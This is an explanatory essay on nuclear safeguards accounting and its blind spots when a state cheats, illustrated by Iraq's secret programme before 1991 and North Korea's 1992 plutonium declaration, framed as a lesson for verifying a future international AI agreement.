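# Arms control verification based on a state's own accounts when the state itself may be cheating

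## How nuclear accounting works and where it trusts the state

Arms control verification checks whether states keep to limits they have accepted. Much of it begins with a government counting what it holds and reporting the figure, which outsiders then test. Nuclear safeguards, the records and inspections meant to confirm that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, have worked this way since the early 1970s. Under proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence, verification would also start from each government's own record of its AI chips and data centres. In both fields, the government that keeps the count may itself be breaking the rules, so the value of its account depends on how much outsiders can check without its help.

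### The treaty and the agency

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and promises under Article II not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires it to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, which in practice means uranium, plutonium and thorium. The treaty had 191 parties by late 2019, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020).

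The treaty assigns verification to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. The agency promotes nuclear energy and guards against its military use. According to the IAEA Bulletin, its safeguards department employs around 870 people, including about 275 inspectors who regularly go into the field, and more than 1,300 facilities and other locations are under safeguards. The inspectors have no power to compel anyone. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states, can demand a remedy and report the case to the UN Security Council.

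Early plans for international control went much further than verification. An American proposal of 1946 would have put the most sensitive nuclear plants under international operation, and some of its supporters hoped for an international body that owned the material. Jennekens (1988), then head of safeguards at the IAEA, called the idea of such an owner "simply not viable" and wrote that verification of national activities had taken its place. The IAEA therefore has to check accounts kept by states, rather than keeping its own as an owner would have.

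The terms of that check come from a committee that the Board set up in April 1970 and opened to all member states. Nearly 50 took part, and they finished in March 1971 after 82 meetings. The result was the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists know by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It is the model for the comprehensive safeguards agreement that each non-nuclear-weapon state signs, and its wording becomes binding only through those agreements. Article 7 of Iran's agreement with the IAEA, for example, repeats the model's paragraph 7 almost word for word.

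Paragraph 7 requires each government to run a state system of accounting and control (SSAC), meaning the national authority, records and reports it uses to count its nuclear material and declare it to the IAEA. The agency then verifies the system's findings, and must make independent measurements and observations to do so. Paragraph 31 requires the agency to make "full use" of the state's system and avoid unnecessarily duplicating the state's accounting work.

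These two duties are in tension, and the compromise between them allows lighter inspection of states that keep good accounts. Paragraph 81 makes the quality of the national system one of the criteria for how often inspectors come. That quality includes how promptly reports arrive, how well they match the agency's own measurements, and how independent plant operators are of the accounting authority. The IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, an article from the system's first years, describes how far inspection could be reduced. Where a national authority continuously re-verified its own plants, the Board had accepted that the agency might look only for larger losses, and the agency would verify the stock less often than the state did. The agency could increase its effort again if the national system fell short. It remained responsible throughout for detecting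 diversion, the removal of declared material for weapons or for unknown purposes.

### From the plant to Vienna

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes the path an accounting report takes. The unit of accounting is the material balance area, a plant or part of a plant arranged so that the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters or leaves it. Most facilities form a single area, but large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, may need several.

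When a drum of plutonium oxide reaches a fuel factory, the operator records the weight given by the sending plant, then weighs and samples the material. If its own figure differs from the sender's, the operator reports a shipper/receiver difference. The report goes to the national authority, which sends it to the IAEA in Vienna within 30 days of the end of the month. National authorities vary widely in how closely they check the figures before sending them. According to the IAEA, most national systems in the 1970s checked only that an operator was able to account for its material, and only some also verified continuously that it had done so.

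At least once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, this means stopping the process, cleaning out the equipment and measuring whatever is there. A second report, the material balance report, then goes to Vienna by the same route. It compares the measured stock with the stock expected from the records.

Nuclear accounting starts with the state's initial report, a full inventory of the nuclear material subject to safeguards. The state files it within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement enters into force. The agency uses the report to set up its own inventory for the country, then updates that inventory using the state's later reports and the results of inspections. Material that the state leaves out of the initial report does not appear in the opening figure of any later balance.

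### What the balance catches

The central calculation in nuclear accounting is the material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between the stock that the records imply and the stock that people actually measure. In its simplest form:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Take a factory that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 110 kg. If the operator measures 109.8 kg at the end of the year, then

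MUF = 100 + 40 − 30 − 109.8 = 0.2 kg

Real balances carry further terms for waste, accidental loss and plutonium made or uranium consumed in a reactor, but the logic is the same.

The IAEA handbook treats a positive MUF as an estimate of the quantity that might have been available for diversion. It is not proof that anyone took anything. At a reactor, where inspectors count whole fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. At a plant that handles material in bulk, it almost never is, because every weighing and sample carries some error. In 1983 that error was generally around 1 per cent of the material measured, according to an IAEA booklet (1983) on the aims and limits of its safeguards. On 110 kg, 1 per cent is 1.1 kg, so a discrepancy of 0.2 kg would raise no alarm.

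Whether a discrepancy matters also depends on how much material a bomb takes. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The agency tries to detect the loss of one significant quantity before a state could turn it into a weapon, which for separated plutonium means within about a month. At a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error equals one significant quantity. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that at the biggest reprocessing plants, accounting alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year. Seals and cameras have to compensate for some of this shortfall.

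Better instruments reduce measurement error, but the weakness that matters most for a dishonest state is in the formula itself. The formula registers only material that crosses the area's boundary between one inventory and the next. Suppose the government in the example controls another 20 kg of plutonium, two and a half significant quantities, which it never recorded and keeps in another building. The factory's opening stock is still 100 kg, its closing stock is still 109.8 kg, and MUF is still 0.2 kg. Adding the hidden material to both stocks would not change MUF, since (100 + 20) + 40 − 30 − (109.8 + 20) is also 0.2.

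The same factory can illustrate several kinds of conduct:

| What happens | Opening stock | Receipts | Shipments | Measured closing stock | MUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest operation | 100 kg | 40 kg | 30 kg | 109.8 kg | 0.2 kg |
| 20 kg leaves with no entry | 100 kg | 40 kg | 30 kg | 89.8 kg | 20.2 kg |
| 20 kg leaves under a false shipping entry | 100 kg | 40 kg | 50 kg | 89.8 kg | 0.2 kg |
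| 20 kg never entered, kept elsewhere | 100 kg | 40 kg | 30 kg | 109.8 kg | 0.2 kg |
| 20 kg never entered, brought into the factory | 100 kg | 40 kg | 30 kg | 129.8 kg | −19.8 kg |

Inspectors detect crude removal of material at once. They also detect a careless attempt to run hidden material through a declared plant, because they find more material than the records allow for. A state that wants its accounts to balance can cheat in two ways, by making a false entry or by leaving one out.

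A state might hide the removal of nuclear material by inventing a shipment, overstating the plutonium lost in waste, or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Each of these lies makes a claim about a physical object that inspectors can test. They can check with the supposed recipient of a shipment, and they can use detectors to measure the contents of waste drums and fuel assemblies. These checks test the correctness of the account, meaning whether what the state has declared is accurate.

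When a state omits an entry, an inspector has no claim to test. The inspector could measure every gram in a declared factory perfectly and learn nothing about an undeclared building. To establish completeness, which means that the state has declared everything it was obliged to declare, the inspector would have to look beyond the declared sites, unless the hidden programme draws on them.

A government without its own enrichment or reprocessing plant might need to take material from a safeguarded site, or put undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor to breed plutonium. The IAEA designed its procedures to detect both. When nuclear material moves between countries, the exporter and the importer both report it, and the IAEA booklet described collusion between two states as improbable. These checks do not cover a country that works from its own ore. The full accounting rules apply only once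 uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so they exclude mines and ore mills. According to the booklet, the government alone is responsible for reporting material produced at home.

### A thief and a government

The national system does defend against cheating by someone other than the state. An expert group that the IAEA convened in Tokyo in November 1973 described the system's purpose as stopping diversion by "operators, individuals or groups" within the state's jurisdiction, meaning thieves and dishonest plant managers.

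An employee who carries plutonium out of the factory a few grams at a time may be able to doctor the factory's own log but cannot alter the supplier's or the customer's records, so MUF will creep upwards over the months. The national authority wants to know about such theft and can call on the law and the police if it finds out. According to the IAEA article, national systems were expected to take stock more often than the agency and to search for smaller losses. Even a small amount of plutonium is dangerous in a thief's hands because it is highly toxic, whereas a government that wants a bomb needs kilograms.

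When the government itself is diverting material, it can use the same accounting system to hide the diversion. The authority that receives the operator's report, and would normally question it, can write the false figure itself. It can also tell the sending and receiving plants to enter matching numbers, so that no shipper/receiver difference appears. The separation between plant operators and accounting officials, which INFCIRC/153 counts in a state's favour, protects the government against diversion by its operators, but it gives outsiders little protection when both groups answer to a government that has decided to cheat.

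In its 1983 booklet, the agency called the assumption that any state might divert material basic to the whole operation, and compared it to screening every passenger at an airport, which accuses nobody in particular. Yet under the rules on how much to inspect, a state with a well-kept national accounting system gets lighter inspection. Good accounts are evidence of competence, and a competent government with a secret programme has every reason to keep excellent accounts of its other nuclear activities.

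### Why the drafters accepted the gap

INFCIRC/153 gives the agency a duty that covers all of a state's nuclear material, but it ties most of the agency's inspection rights to the state's declarations. It provides for three kinds of inspection.

- Ad hoc inspections let the agency verify the initial report and any changes since, and check material as it enters or leaves the country. To verify the initial report, inspectors may go to any location where that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material.
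- Routine inspections are the regular visits that follow. Inspectors compare reports with records and make their own measurements, but they have access only to the records and to "strategic points", places in each plant that the agency and the state have agreed in advance. The state gets at least 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week elsewhere, although the agency may make some of these visits unannounced.
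- Special inspections go beyond the routine ones. The agency may seek one when it considers the state's information inadequate, and the visit may extend to a place that the state has not declared. Inspectors must consult the state first and need its agreement to enter. If it refuses, the dispute can go to the Board, which can call on the state to act without delay when the matter is urgent.

Except in special inspections, inspectors go to places identified in the state's own paperwork. Carlson and colleagues, two of whom had worked in the IAEA's safeguards department, explain why the agency accepted this limit. The agency believed that if a state built a wholly separate programme, with no material passing to or from its declared plants, inspectors using the methods of the day would find no observable signs of it. The political objection was at least as strong: governments would not accept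 "a kind of international police organization" whose inspectors roamed their territory looking for hidden plants. States also had their own means of detecting secret nuclear work, and a government that found something was expected to tell the IAEA.

On the last two points, Carlson and colleagues quote a 1983 article rather than the committee's records. The article shows how the agency defended the arrangement a dozen years later, so it is weaker evidence of what delegates argued in 1970 and 1971. The text the delegates produced fits the explanation reasonably well. It requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, to request only the minimum information it needs, and to avoid undue interference in a state's nuclear industry.

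Of the three reasons, the reliance on national intelligence was the most important and the least well supported. The IAEA booklet called it "probable" that intelligence services would spot the construction of any significant undeclared plant, and added that the state which discovered it "would be free" to tell the Board. A government that was free to report but not obliged to might keep quiet to protect a source or spare an ally, and most members of the treaty had no means of looking for themselves. The agency had no access to national intelligence services and no authority to run its own intelligence operation. It was short of money even for the sites it knew about, and in 1981 its inspectors carried out only about 54 per cent of the routine inspection effort that it had agreed with states.

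There is a dispute about whether the gap lay in the rules. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, which draws on a detailed history of the negotiations, says that even some former inspectors wrongly believed they could verify only declared material. The wording of INFCIRC/153 supports that reading. Paragraph 2 gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure safeguards on all material in all peaceful nuclear activities. Paragraph 19 lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify that material "required to be safeguarded" has not been diverted, whether or not the state declared it.

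So the everyday means of meeting the legal duty did not cover its full scope. The special inspection was supposed to close this gap, but the agency could ask for one only if it had grounds for thinking a state's information was inadequate. Visits to declared plants were unlikely to provide those grounds if a secret programme did not involve the plants. This was still the case in 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme exposed the gap. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the safeguards agreement, widened the agency's access only afterwards.

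## Iraq before 1991: accounts that balanced beside a secret programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement in 1972. During the 1980s it built a secret nuclear weapons programme while IAEA inspectors visited its declared reactors. The agency's Board never found it in violation during those years. The programme came to light only after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed in early 1991.

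### What Iraq declared

Iraq's declared nuclear work centred on the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, about 30 km south of Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists what the IAEA inspected there: a Soviet research reactor, a French research reactor, a small laboratory for making fuel, and a store. These areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Inspectors came twice a year. The rules for routine inspections allowed them only at agreed points in the declared facilities, so the rest of Tuwaitha was closed to them.

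Khidhir Hamza, a senior official in the weapons programme who later defected, said that Iraqi staff rehearsed answers for days before inspection visits and escorted the inspectors along fixed paths, out of sight of the buildings that housed secret research. An article from the Middle East Policy Council repeats his account. The agency learned of many of those buildings only after the war, from aerial photographs.

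The same article alleges that Iraq learned the agency's methods by having one of its physicists, Abdul-Wahid Al-Saji, serve as an IAEA inspector. The agency's Action Team ran the post-war inspections. Its fourth consolidated report, the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997), describes how Iraq made secret purchases through a front company of its intelligence service, and hid and destroyed equipment. Neither required a former inspector, so the allegation remains unconfirmed. Al-Saji's experience may have helped, but Iraq could have learned much about the agency's methods without it, because INFCIRC/153 is public and every government under safeguards knows which points in its plants inspectors may visit.

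The most dangerous material at Tuwaitha was the highly enriched uranium in the reactor fuel. According to the Middle East Policy Council article, Iraq had about 26 kg of it in fresh or lightly used fuel, roughly enough for one bomb. The agency's last check of this material before the war was in November 1990, three months after the invasion of Kuwait. On 27 November the agency announced that it could account for everything under safeguards, a British minister told Parliament a week later (Hansard, 1990).

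Post-war inspections supported that announcement. In May 1991 inspectors quickly located most of the safeguarded material, although Iraqi staff had moved the used fuel out of Tuwaitha at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland. The Iraqis readily showed them the pits and helped with the measurements. Iraq's declared account of the reactor fuel had been correct.

### The programme outside the accounts

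Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs uranium with more than 90 per cent. Raising the proportion is called enrichment. Iraq's leaders committed to enrichment after June 1981, when Israel bombed Osirak, a large French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha that was about to start up.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS). A separator sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then dropped it for cheaper ones. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), the method appealed to Iraq because the open literature described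 it well, Iraqi workshops could make the prototypes, and the main equipment was not on international export control lists.

Iraqi engineers developed their separators at Tuwaitha, the same site the inspectors visited. In 1987 a Yugoslav firm won the contract for a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq used the plans to build a duplicate at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km north-west of the capital. If an enemy found and destroyed one plant, the other might survive. Another team worked on gas centrifuges, cylinders that separate uranium by spinning it at very high speed. German experts gave this team secret design drawings, and it aimed to open a plant with 1,000 machines in 1994.

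In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Jay Davis, an American physicist, and David Kay, who led three of the post-war inspection teams, estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and staff between 1981 and 1991 may have been worth $5 billion to $10 billion. The main hall of the enrichment plant at Tarmiya had room for 70 separators, of which 8 were running when the war began. At its design capacity, the plant would have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

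Actual output was far lower. Albright, who took part in the inspections, later studied monthly progress reports that inspectors had seized in Baghdad. The eight separators at Tarmiya had their best month in November 1990, when they produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 per cent, roughly a twentieth of what the design called for. Albright puts the plant's design capacity at about 13 kg a year and thinks it might have produced only a few kilograms unless the engineers solved their problems. At Ash Sharqat the buildings were 80 to 90 per cent complete, but Iraq had installed no separators. The inspectors' early estimates therefore overstated how close Iraq was to a bomb, but they did not overstate how much it had built unnoticed.

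All of this needed uranium. In its 1997 statement *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687*, Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate listed 539 tonnes held as oxide or yellowcake, the concentrate that ore mills produce. Iraq's safeguarded reactor fuel contained 127 kg. According to Thorne, Iraq had never reported nearly 400 tonnes of its uranium to the IAEA. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of Iraq's phosphate fertiliser industry.

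Checking Iraq's declared accounts could not have exposed this programme, because its uranium did not pass through the stocks that inspectors measured at Tuwaitha. Iraq had not needed to falsify its initial report either, since it signed its agreement about a decade before the enrichment work began. It broke the agreement later by not reporting uranium it had purified to the point where the full accounting rules applied. The hidden material at issue when the Board condemned Iraq in July 1991 included about 100 tonnes of purified uranium oxide.

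The accounting system's best chance of a warning came from the imported uranium, because the sellers held records that Iraq could not alter. But even complete foreign sales records would not have included the 168 tonnes of yellowcake that Iraq said it had extracted at home.

### Plutonium from a safeguarded reactor

Iraq also cheated inside a facility that the IAEA inspected. From 1988 it used the Soviet-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha to make plutonium in secret. According to Davis and Kay, staff took a dummy fuel bundle meant only for display, filled it with uranium and put it in the reactor. They then extracted about 3 grams of plutonium. They obtained another 3 grams from fuel that Iraq had exempted from safeguards with the agency's approval.

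Six grams of plutonium is less than a thousandth of the 8 kg that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), a record of the Board's debate that September, reports that the dummy bundle's 46 fuel pins, which held about 11 kg of uranium, had yielded 3 grams. At that rate, Iraq would have had to pass some 29 tonnes of uranium through the reactor to get 8 kg. Iraq was practising chemical separation, and had made another 11 kg of uranium into fuel elements to continue the work.

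Ordinary accounting would probably have missed both batches. The uranium in the display bundle never appeared in the accounts. If staff loaded it after one inspection and removed it before the next, inspectors who counted the declared fuel would find every piece in place. To detect it, they would have needed to see the extra pins in the reactor or find a trace of them in its operating records. The other fuel was no longer part of the balance once the agency had exempted it.

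Iraq's defence showed how much the operating records depended on the operator. Iraq argued that the IAEA knew the reactor's specifications and should have asked the staff to record the irradiation. Germany's representative on the Board replied that a state wishing to comply would have recorded it without being asked, and that the IAEA might well have exempted such a small quantity if Iraq had reported it.

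Albright and Hamza (1998) write in *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq originally intended to use Osirak for a larger version of the same scheme. Iraqi teams calculated that the reactor could make 5 to 7 kg of plutonium a year from undeclared uranium. They planned to remove the uranium before each visit by inspectors or French staff, and had worked out how to defeat the cameras. Hamza wrote the plan for acquiring these facilities, so this is a participant's account. Iraq officially denied any such intention and put the reactor's maximum output at 2 kg a year. Israel destroyed Osirak before it started up, so nobody learned whether inspectors would have caught the fraud.

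### The plan to seize the reactor fuel

The third scheme was the kind of cheating that nuclear accounting is designed to detect. In mid-August 1990, about two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered the programme to take the safeguarded reactor fuel. Engineers were to extract the highly enriched uranium, enrich part of it further and build one bomb within six months.

Inspectors came in November, about three months after the order, and the fuel was still there. According to the Middle East Policy Council article, Iraq intended to divert the material after that inspection and to have the uranium in metal form for a weapon by April 1991. The agency's announcement that nothing was missing was therefore true, but it gave no warning of the planned diversion.

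Accounting would have exposed the theft at the next inspection, because reactor fuel comes in pieces that inspectors can count and Iraq could not easily have explained the loss of its whole stock. But inspectors visited only twice a year and might not have returned until about May 1991. If the engineers had kept to their timetable, the metal would have been ready a month earlier. They were several months behind when the bombing began in mid-January, and Albright thinks they were unlikely to finish a device before the summer or the end of the year. In that case, inspectors could have raised the alarm before the bomb was ready, but they would have had no power to take the fuel back.

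The plan seems to have been a response to the crisis over Kuwait. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) describes the evidence as consistent with a crash programme devised in August or September 1990, separate from the long-term effort. Albright found signs that Iraq had been tempted to use safeguarded material earlier. An Iraqi study from 1987 calculated how much faster Tarmiya could produce bomb material starting with 1.7 tonnes of slightly enriched uranium. Iraq held almost exactly that amount of Italian-supplied uranium under safeguards. The study's author denied knowing of this stock, and Iraq never diverted it. Safeguards may have deterred Iraq from touching declared material while it still had reason to avoid detection. By August 1990 it was already under international sanctions and expected a war.

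### How the programme came to light

UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire and required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons material and related facilities within 15 days. The IAEA would inspect what Iraq declared and any other site chosen by a new UN Special Commission. Governments supplied the inspectors with intelligence, which the agency had never used in its routine work.

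Iraq's answers changed as outsiders learned more. The dates below come largely from Thorne and from the IAEA's companion chronology of Iraq's non-compliance (1991).

| Date | What Iraq admitted | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1991 | Nothing | The resolution's deadline |
| 27 April 1991 | Nuclear material already known to the IAEA, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a yellowcake plant | A letter from the IAEA questioning the first answer |
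| 7 July 1991 | EMIS, centrifuge and chemical enrichment, and laboratory work on plutonium | Photographs of hidden equipment and pressure from the Security Council |
| 27 July 1991 | Further nuclear material, including fuel for secret plutonium production | The return of the inspectors |
| 14–21 October 1991 | Research on nuclear weapons and the true purpose of a weapons plant at Al Atheer | Inspectors' seizure of documents in Baghdad |
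| August 1995 onwards | The crash plan and more about centrifuges and bomb design | The defection of Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the programme |

The first inspection team arrived in May 1991. At Tuwaitha it found buildings that someone had wrecked further after the bombing, rubble brought in from elsewhere and traces of burned records. Iraq said that Tarmiya made electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed that it was equipped to use an enormous amount of power, with 132 one-megawatt transformers beside the main building. The team could rule out a centrifuge plant or a missile factory but could not yet say what the building was for.

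The explanation came from outside the inspection. While the team was in Iraq, a defector who claimed to be an electrical engineer described working on a huge EMIS project. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left. The discs were parts of the separators' magnets. Veterans of the American wartime project studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya, and the evidence began to make sense.

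A second team set out to find them. On 23 June it reached an army site at Abu Ghraib where the equipment had been seen, and photographed some of it through the fence. Guards refused to let the inspectors in. When Iraq opened the site three days later, it was empty. The team had given at least six hours' notice of every inspection so far, and Iraq had used the time to move things or prepare a refusal.

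On 28 June the inspectors arrived without warning at a military transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. Guards again stopped them at the gate but allowed some of them to climb a water tower inside the fence. From the top they saw a convoy of nearly 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other team members drove around the compound, caught up with the convoy and photographed its load. Much of the equipment was uncovered because the drivers had left in a hurry. Iraqi security men fired at the photographers and searched them, but did not find the film. Iraq later assembled a different convoy at Fallujah and let the inspectors examine it for two days. They found that it did not contain the missing equipment.

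The photographs proved that Iraq had a large undeclared programme, and nine days later Iraq declared its enrichment work. On 18 July the IAEA's Board formally found Iraq in non-compliance, the first such finding against any party to the NPT. Iraq still denied that it had tried to build a weapon. In September inspectors found the programme's records in two Baghdad buildings and were trapped in a car park for four days because they refused to give up the records. Iraq did not admit to any weapons research until 14 October.

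The war had already exposed part of the programme by accident. One American aircraft, diverted from another mission, hit the largest building at Tarmiya with a few rockets. When reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment, the coalition realised the site mattered, and it later destroyed both Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat from the air. Until then, analysts had thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory.

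### Who was to blame

Davis and Kay called the growth of EMIS to industrial scale without detection "a serious failure of international safeguards". They also gave the main argument in the IAEA's defence, which was that the agency safeguarded declared nuclear material, not whole facilities, and that they had found no record of any NPT member asking for a special inspection in Iraq or supplying information to justify one. Thorne adds that the press had speculated about secret work for years, but the agency had no hard information. Kay and Thorne had both worked for the IAEA, though Kay was also among the harshest critics of what inspectors and intelligence services had missed.

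The IAEA's legal duty extended to undeclared material, so the point about the mandate describes its practice better than its duty. The agency could have sought a special inspection, but it had never demanded one anywhere. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former inspector in Iraq, argues that the agency has in practice lost this right by not using it for decades, with minor exceptions in Romania and North Korea. Kelley attributes the disuse to the risk of a major confrontation with the state concerned.

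A stronger defence is that nobody tipped the agency off, but the agency was partly responsible for that. Its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence services, and Davis and Kay thought it would probably have rejected secret information even if a government had offered it. The drafters of INFCIRC/153 had counted on governments to report hidden plants, so this policy weakened the main safeguard against an undeclared programme.

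Governments also kept useful information to themselves. According to the Middle East Policy Council article, British intelligence knew that a shipment of magnets was for Iraq's nuclear programme and let it through to learn which enrichment method Iraq was using. In West Germany, growing official suspicion led a company to cancel a second round of technical training for Iraqis in 1990. Neither episode shows that a government understood the whole programme. Western intelligence services had dismissed EMIS as obsolete, and Iraq hid its use of the method. It buried Tarmiya's power lines and ordered magnet parts from European foundries in rough form, then finished them at home. The IAEA had no satellites or spies, so it had little chance of identifying a plant that Western governments had misread.

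Canada's representative told the Board in September 1991 that the concepts behind INFCIRC/153 were not to blame, because Iraq had deliberately evaded them. This is a poor defence, because the system was meant to detect deliberate evasion. The inspectors had correctly verified the reactor fuel, and the mistake was to treat that result as reassurance about the rest of Iraq. The agency's member states shared responsibility for this mistake, since they had accepted narrow inspections and did not supply the information needed to go further.

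Canada also warned the Board against expecting the same success elsewhere. The inspectors' authority in Iraq came from a ceasefire imposed on a defeated country, and even with it they needed a defector, satellite photographs and a chase through the desert to find the equipment. Later reforms widened the IAEA's access under ordinary safeguards but did not give it the powers it had held in Iraq.

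## North Korea's 1992 declaration: a false account exposed by measurement

Iraq ran most of its secret programme in places that inspectors did not enter, but North Korea showed the IAEA the plant where it had extracted plutonium, described its work there and let inspectors take samples. Within about two months, the sample results began to contradict its description.

### The declared history

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. According to Carlson's *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (2020), it should have concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement within 18 months but took more than six years. The agreement entered into force on 10 April 1992. North Korea had been running a reactor without inspection since 1986 at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of the capital. The reactor produced about 25 megawatts of heat and used natural uranium fuel and graphite, a design well suited to making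 plutonium for weapons. North Korea also had an unfinished plant nearby, six storeys high and 180 metres long, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, saw the plant in May 1992 and said that, if complete, it would certainly count as a reprocessing plant.

North Korea filed its initial report on 4 May 1992. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994), North Korea declared that staff had removed some damaged fuel rods from the reactor and that the Radiochemical Laboratory had processed them in a single campaign in the spring of 1990. By North Korea's account, the rods had held about 130 grams of plutonium. The laboratory had recovered about 90 grams, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity, and lost about 40 grams in waste and equipment. North Korean officials also said that their scientists had separated a few grams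 in 1975, using fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor.

These figures balanced, and an auditor with only the books would have found little to question. A loss of 30 per cent is high, but Albright thinks it possible for a plant just starting up.

The inspectors also collected samples of the separated plutonium and several kinds of waste, and took swipes from the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. The IAEA had only just begun, in Iraq, to use environmental sampling, which is the analysis of swipes, soil or dust for traces of nuclear work. The laboratories could detect a few million-billionths of a gram of plutonium.

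North Korea agreed to the sampling although it was not obliged to. Its technicians improvised a way to reach the most radioactive waste, and officials said that some of the technicians received excessive doses of radiation. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded by PNNL, an American national laboratory, former IAEA staff recall that the North Koreans did not know how much the samples could reveal.

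### Dating the plutonium

Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. The plutonium from the Yongbyon reactor was mostly plutonium-239, with less than 0.5 per cent plutonium-241. Half of any amount of plutonium-241 turns into another element, americium-241, in about 14.3 years. When a plant purifies plutonium, it removes the americium that has already formed. New americium then builds up at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was purified.

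Let P be the number of plutonium-241 atoms left in the sample and A the number of americium-241 atoms. Each americium atom was once a plutonium-241 atom, so the sample started with A + P of them. After t years,

P = (A + P) × e^(−λt)

which gives

t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + A/P)

Here λ is the decay rate, 0.693 divided by 14.3, or about 0.0485 per year. The formula ignores the decay of americium-241, which takes centuries. If a laboratory analyses a sample in mid-1992 and finds 10.2 americium atoms for every 100 atoms of plutonium-241, then t = ln(1.102) / 0.0485, or 2 years, so the plant purified the plutonium in mid-1990. The table gives the calculated ratio for three possible dates.

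| Date of separation | Age in mid-1992 | Americium-241 atoms per 100 plutonium-241 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1991 | 1 year | 5.0 |
| Mid-1990 | 2 years | 10.2 |
| Mid-1989 | 3 years | 15.7 |

Albright's version of the calculation uses an older half-life of 13.2 years, which would shift these dates by less than three months.

If North Korea's account had been true, all the glove box samples would have dated from 1990. The IAEA's analyses instead pointed to separate work in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The method can give a wrong date when batches mix. A swipe containing equal amounts from 1989 and 1991 would give a ratio of about 10.3 and appear to confirm the declared date, so an investigator needs samples from more than one spot.

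Cleaning could also have distorted the apparent age. North Korean operators had washed the inside of the glove boxes with solvents, which might have removed more of one element than the other. The IAEA checked this by sampling nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and found the same kind of inconsistency.

### Comparing the product with the waste

The samples also let the agency test whether the plutonium and the waste came from the same fuel. In a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in. Chemical processing does not change that share. If the plant had processed one lot of fuel in one campaign, the purified plutonium and the traces left in the waste should have contained the same share of plutonium-240.

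The proportion in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the proportion in the plutonium that North Korea presented, which implied that the plant had processed other fuel. According to the PNNL conversations, Blix compared the product and the waste to two gloves that "don't fit".

The isotopes also showed roughly how long the fuel had been in the reactor. The IAEA calculated that the fuel had absorbed more neutrons than North Korea declared, so each rod should have contained more plutonium. This alone could not account for a bomb's worth of plutonium. The declared quantity corresponds to about 70 rods, less than 1 per cent of the reactor's capacity, and longer irradiation would have increased their plutonium only roughly in proportion. The mismatch between product and waste was more serious because it pointed to undeclared fuel.

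### North Korea's explanations

North Korea denied that it had separated any more plutonium and accused the IAEA of misunderstanding. It attributed the mismatch to the 1975 experiment, saying that old waste had mixed with new. This could have explained odd readings in the waste, but it could hardly explain those from the glove boxes in the Radiochemical Laboratory, because construction of the laboratory began only around 1987, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002).

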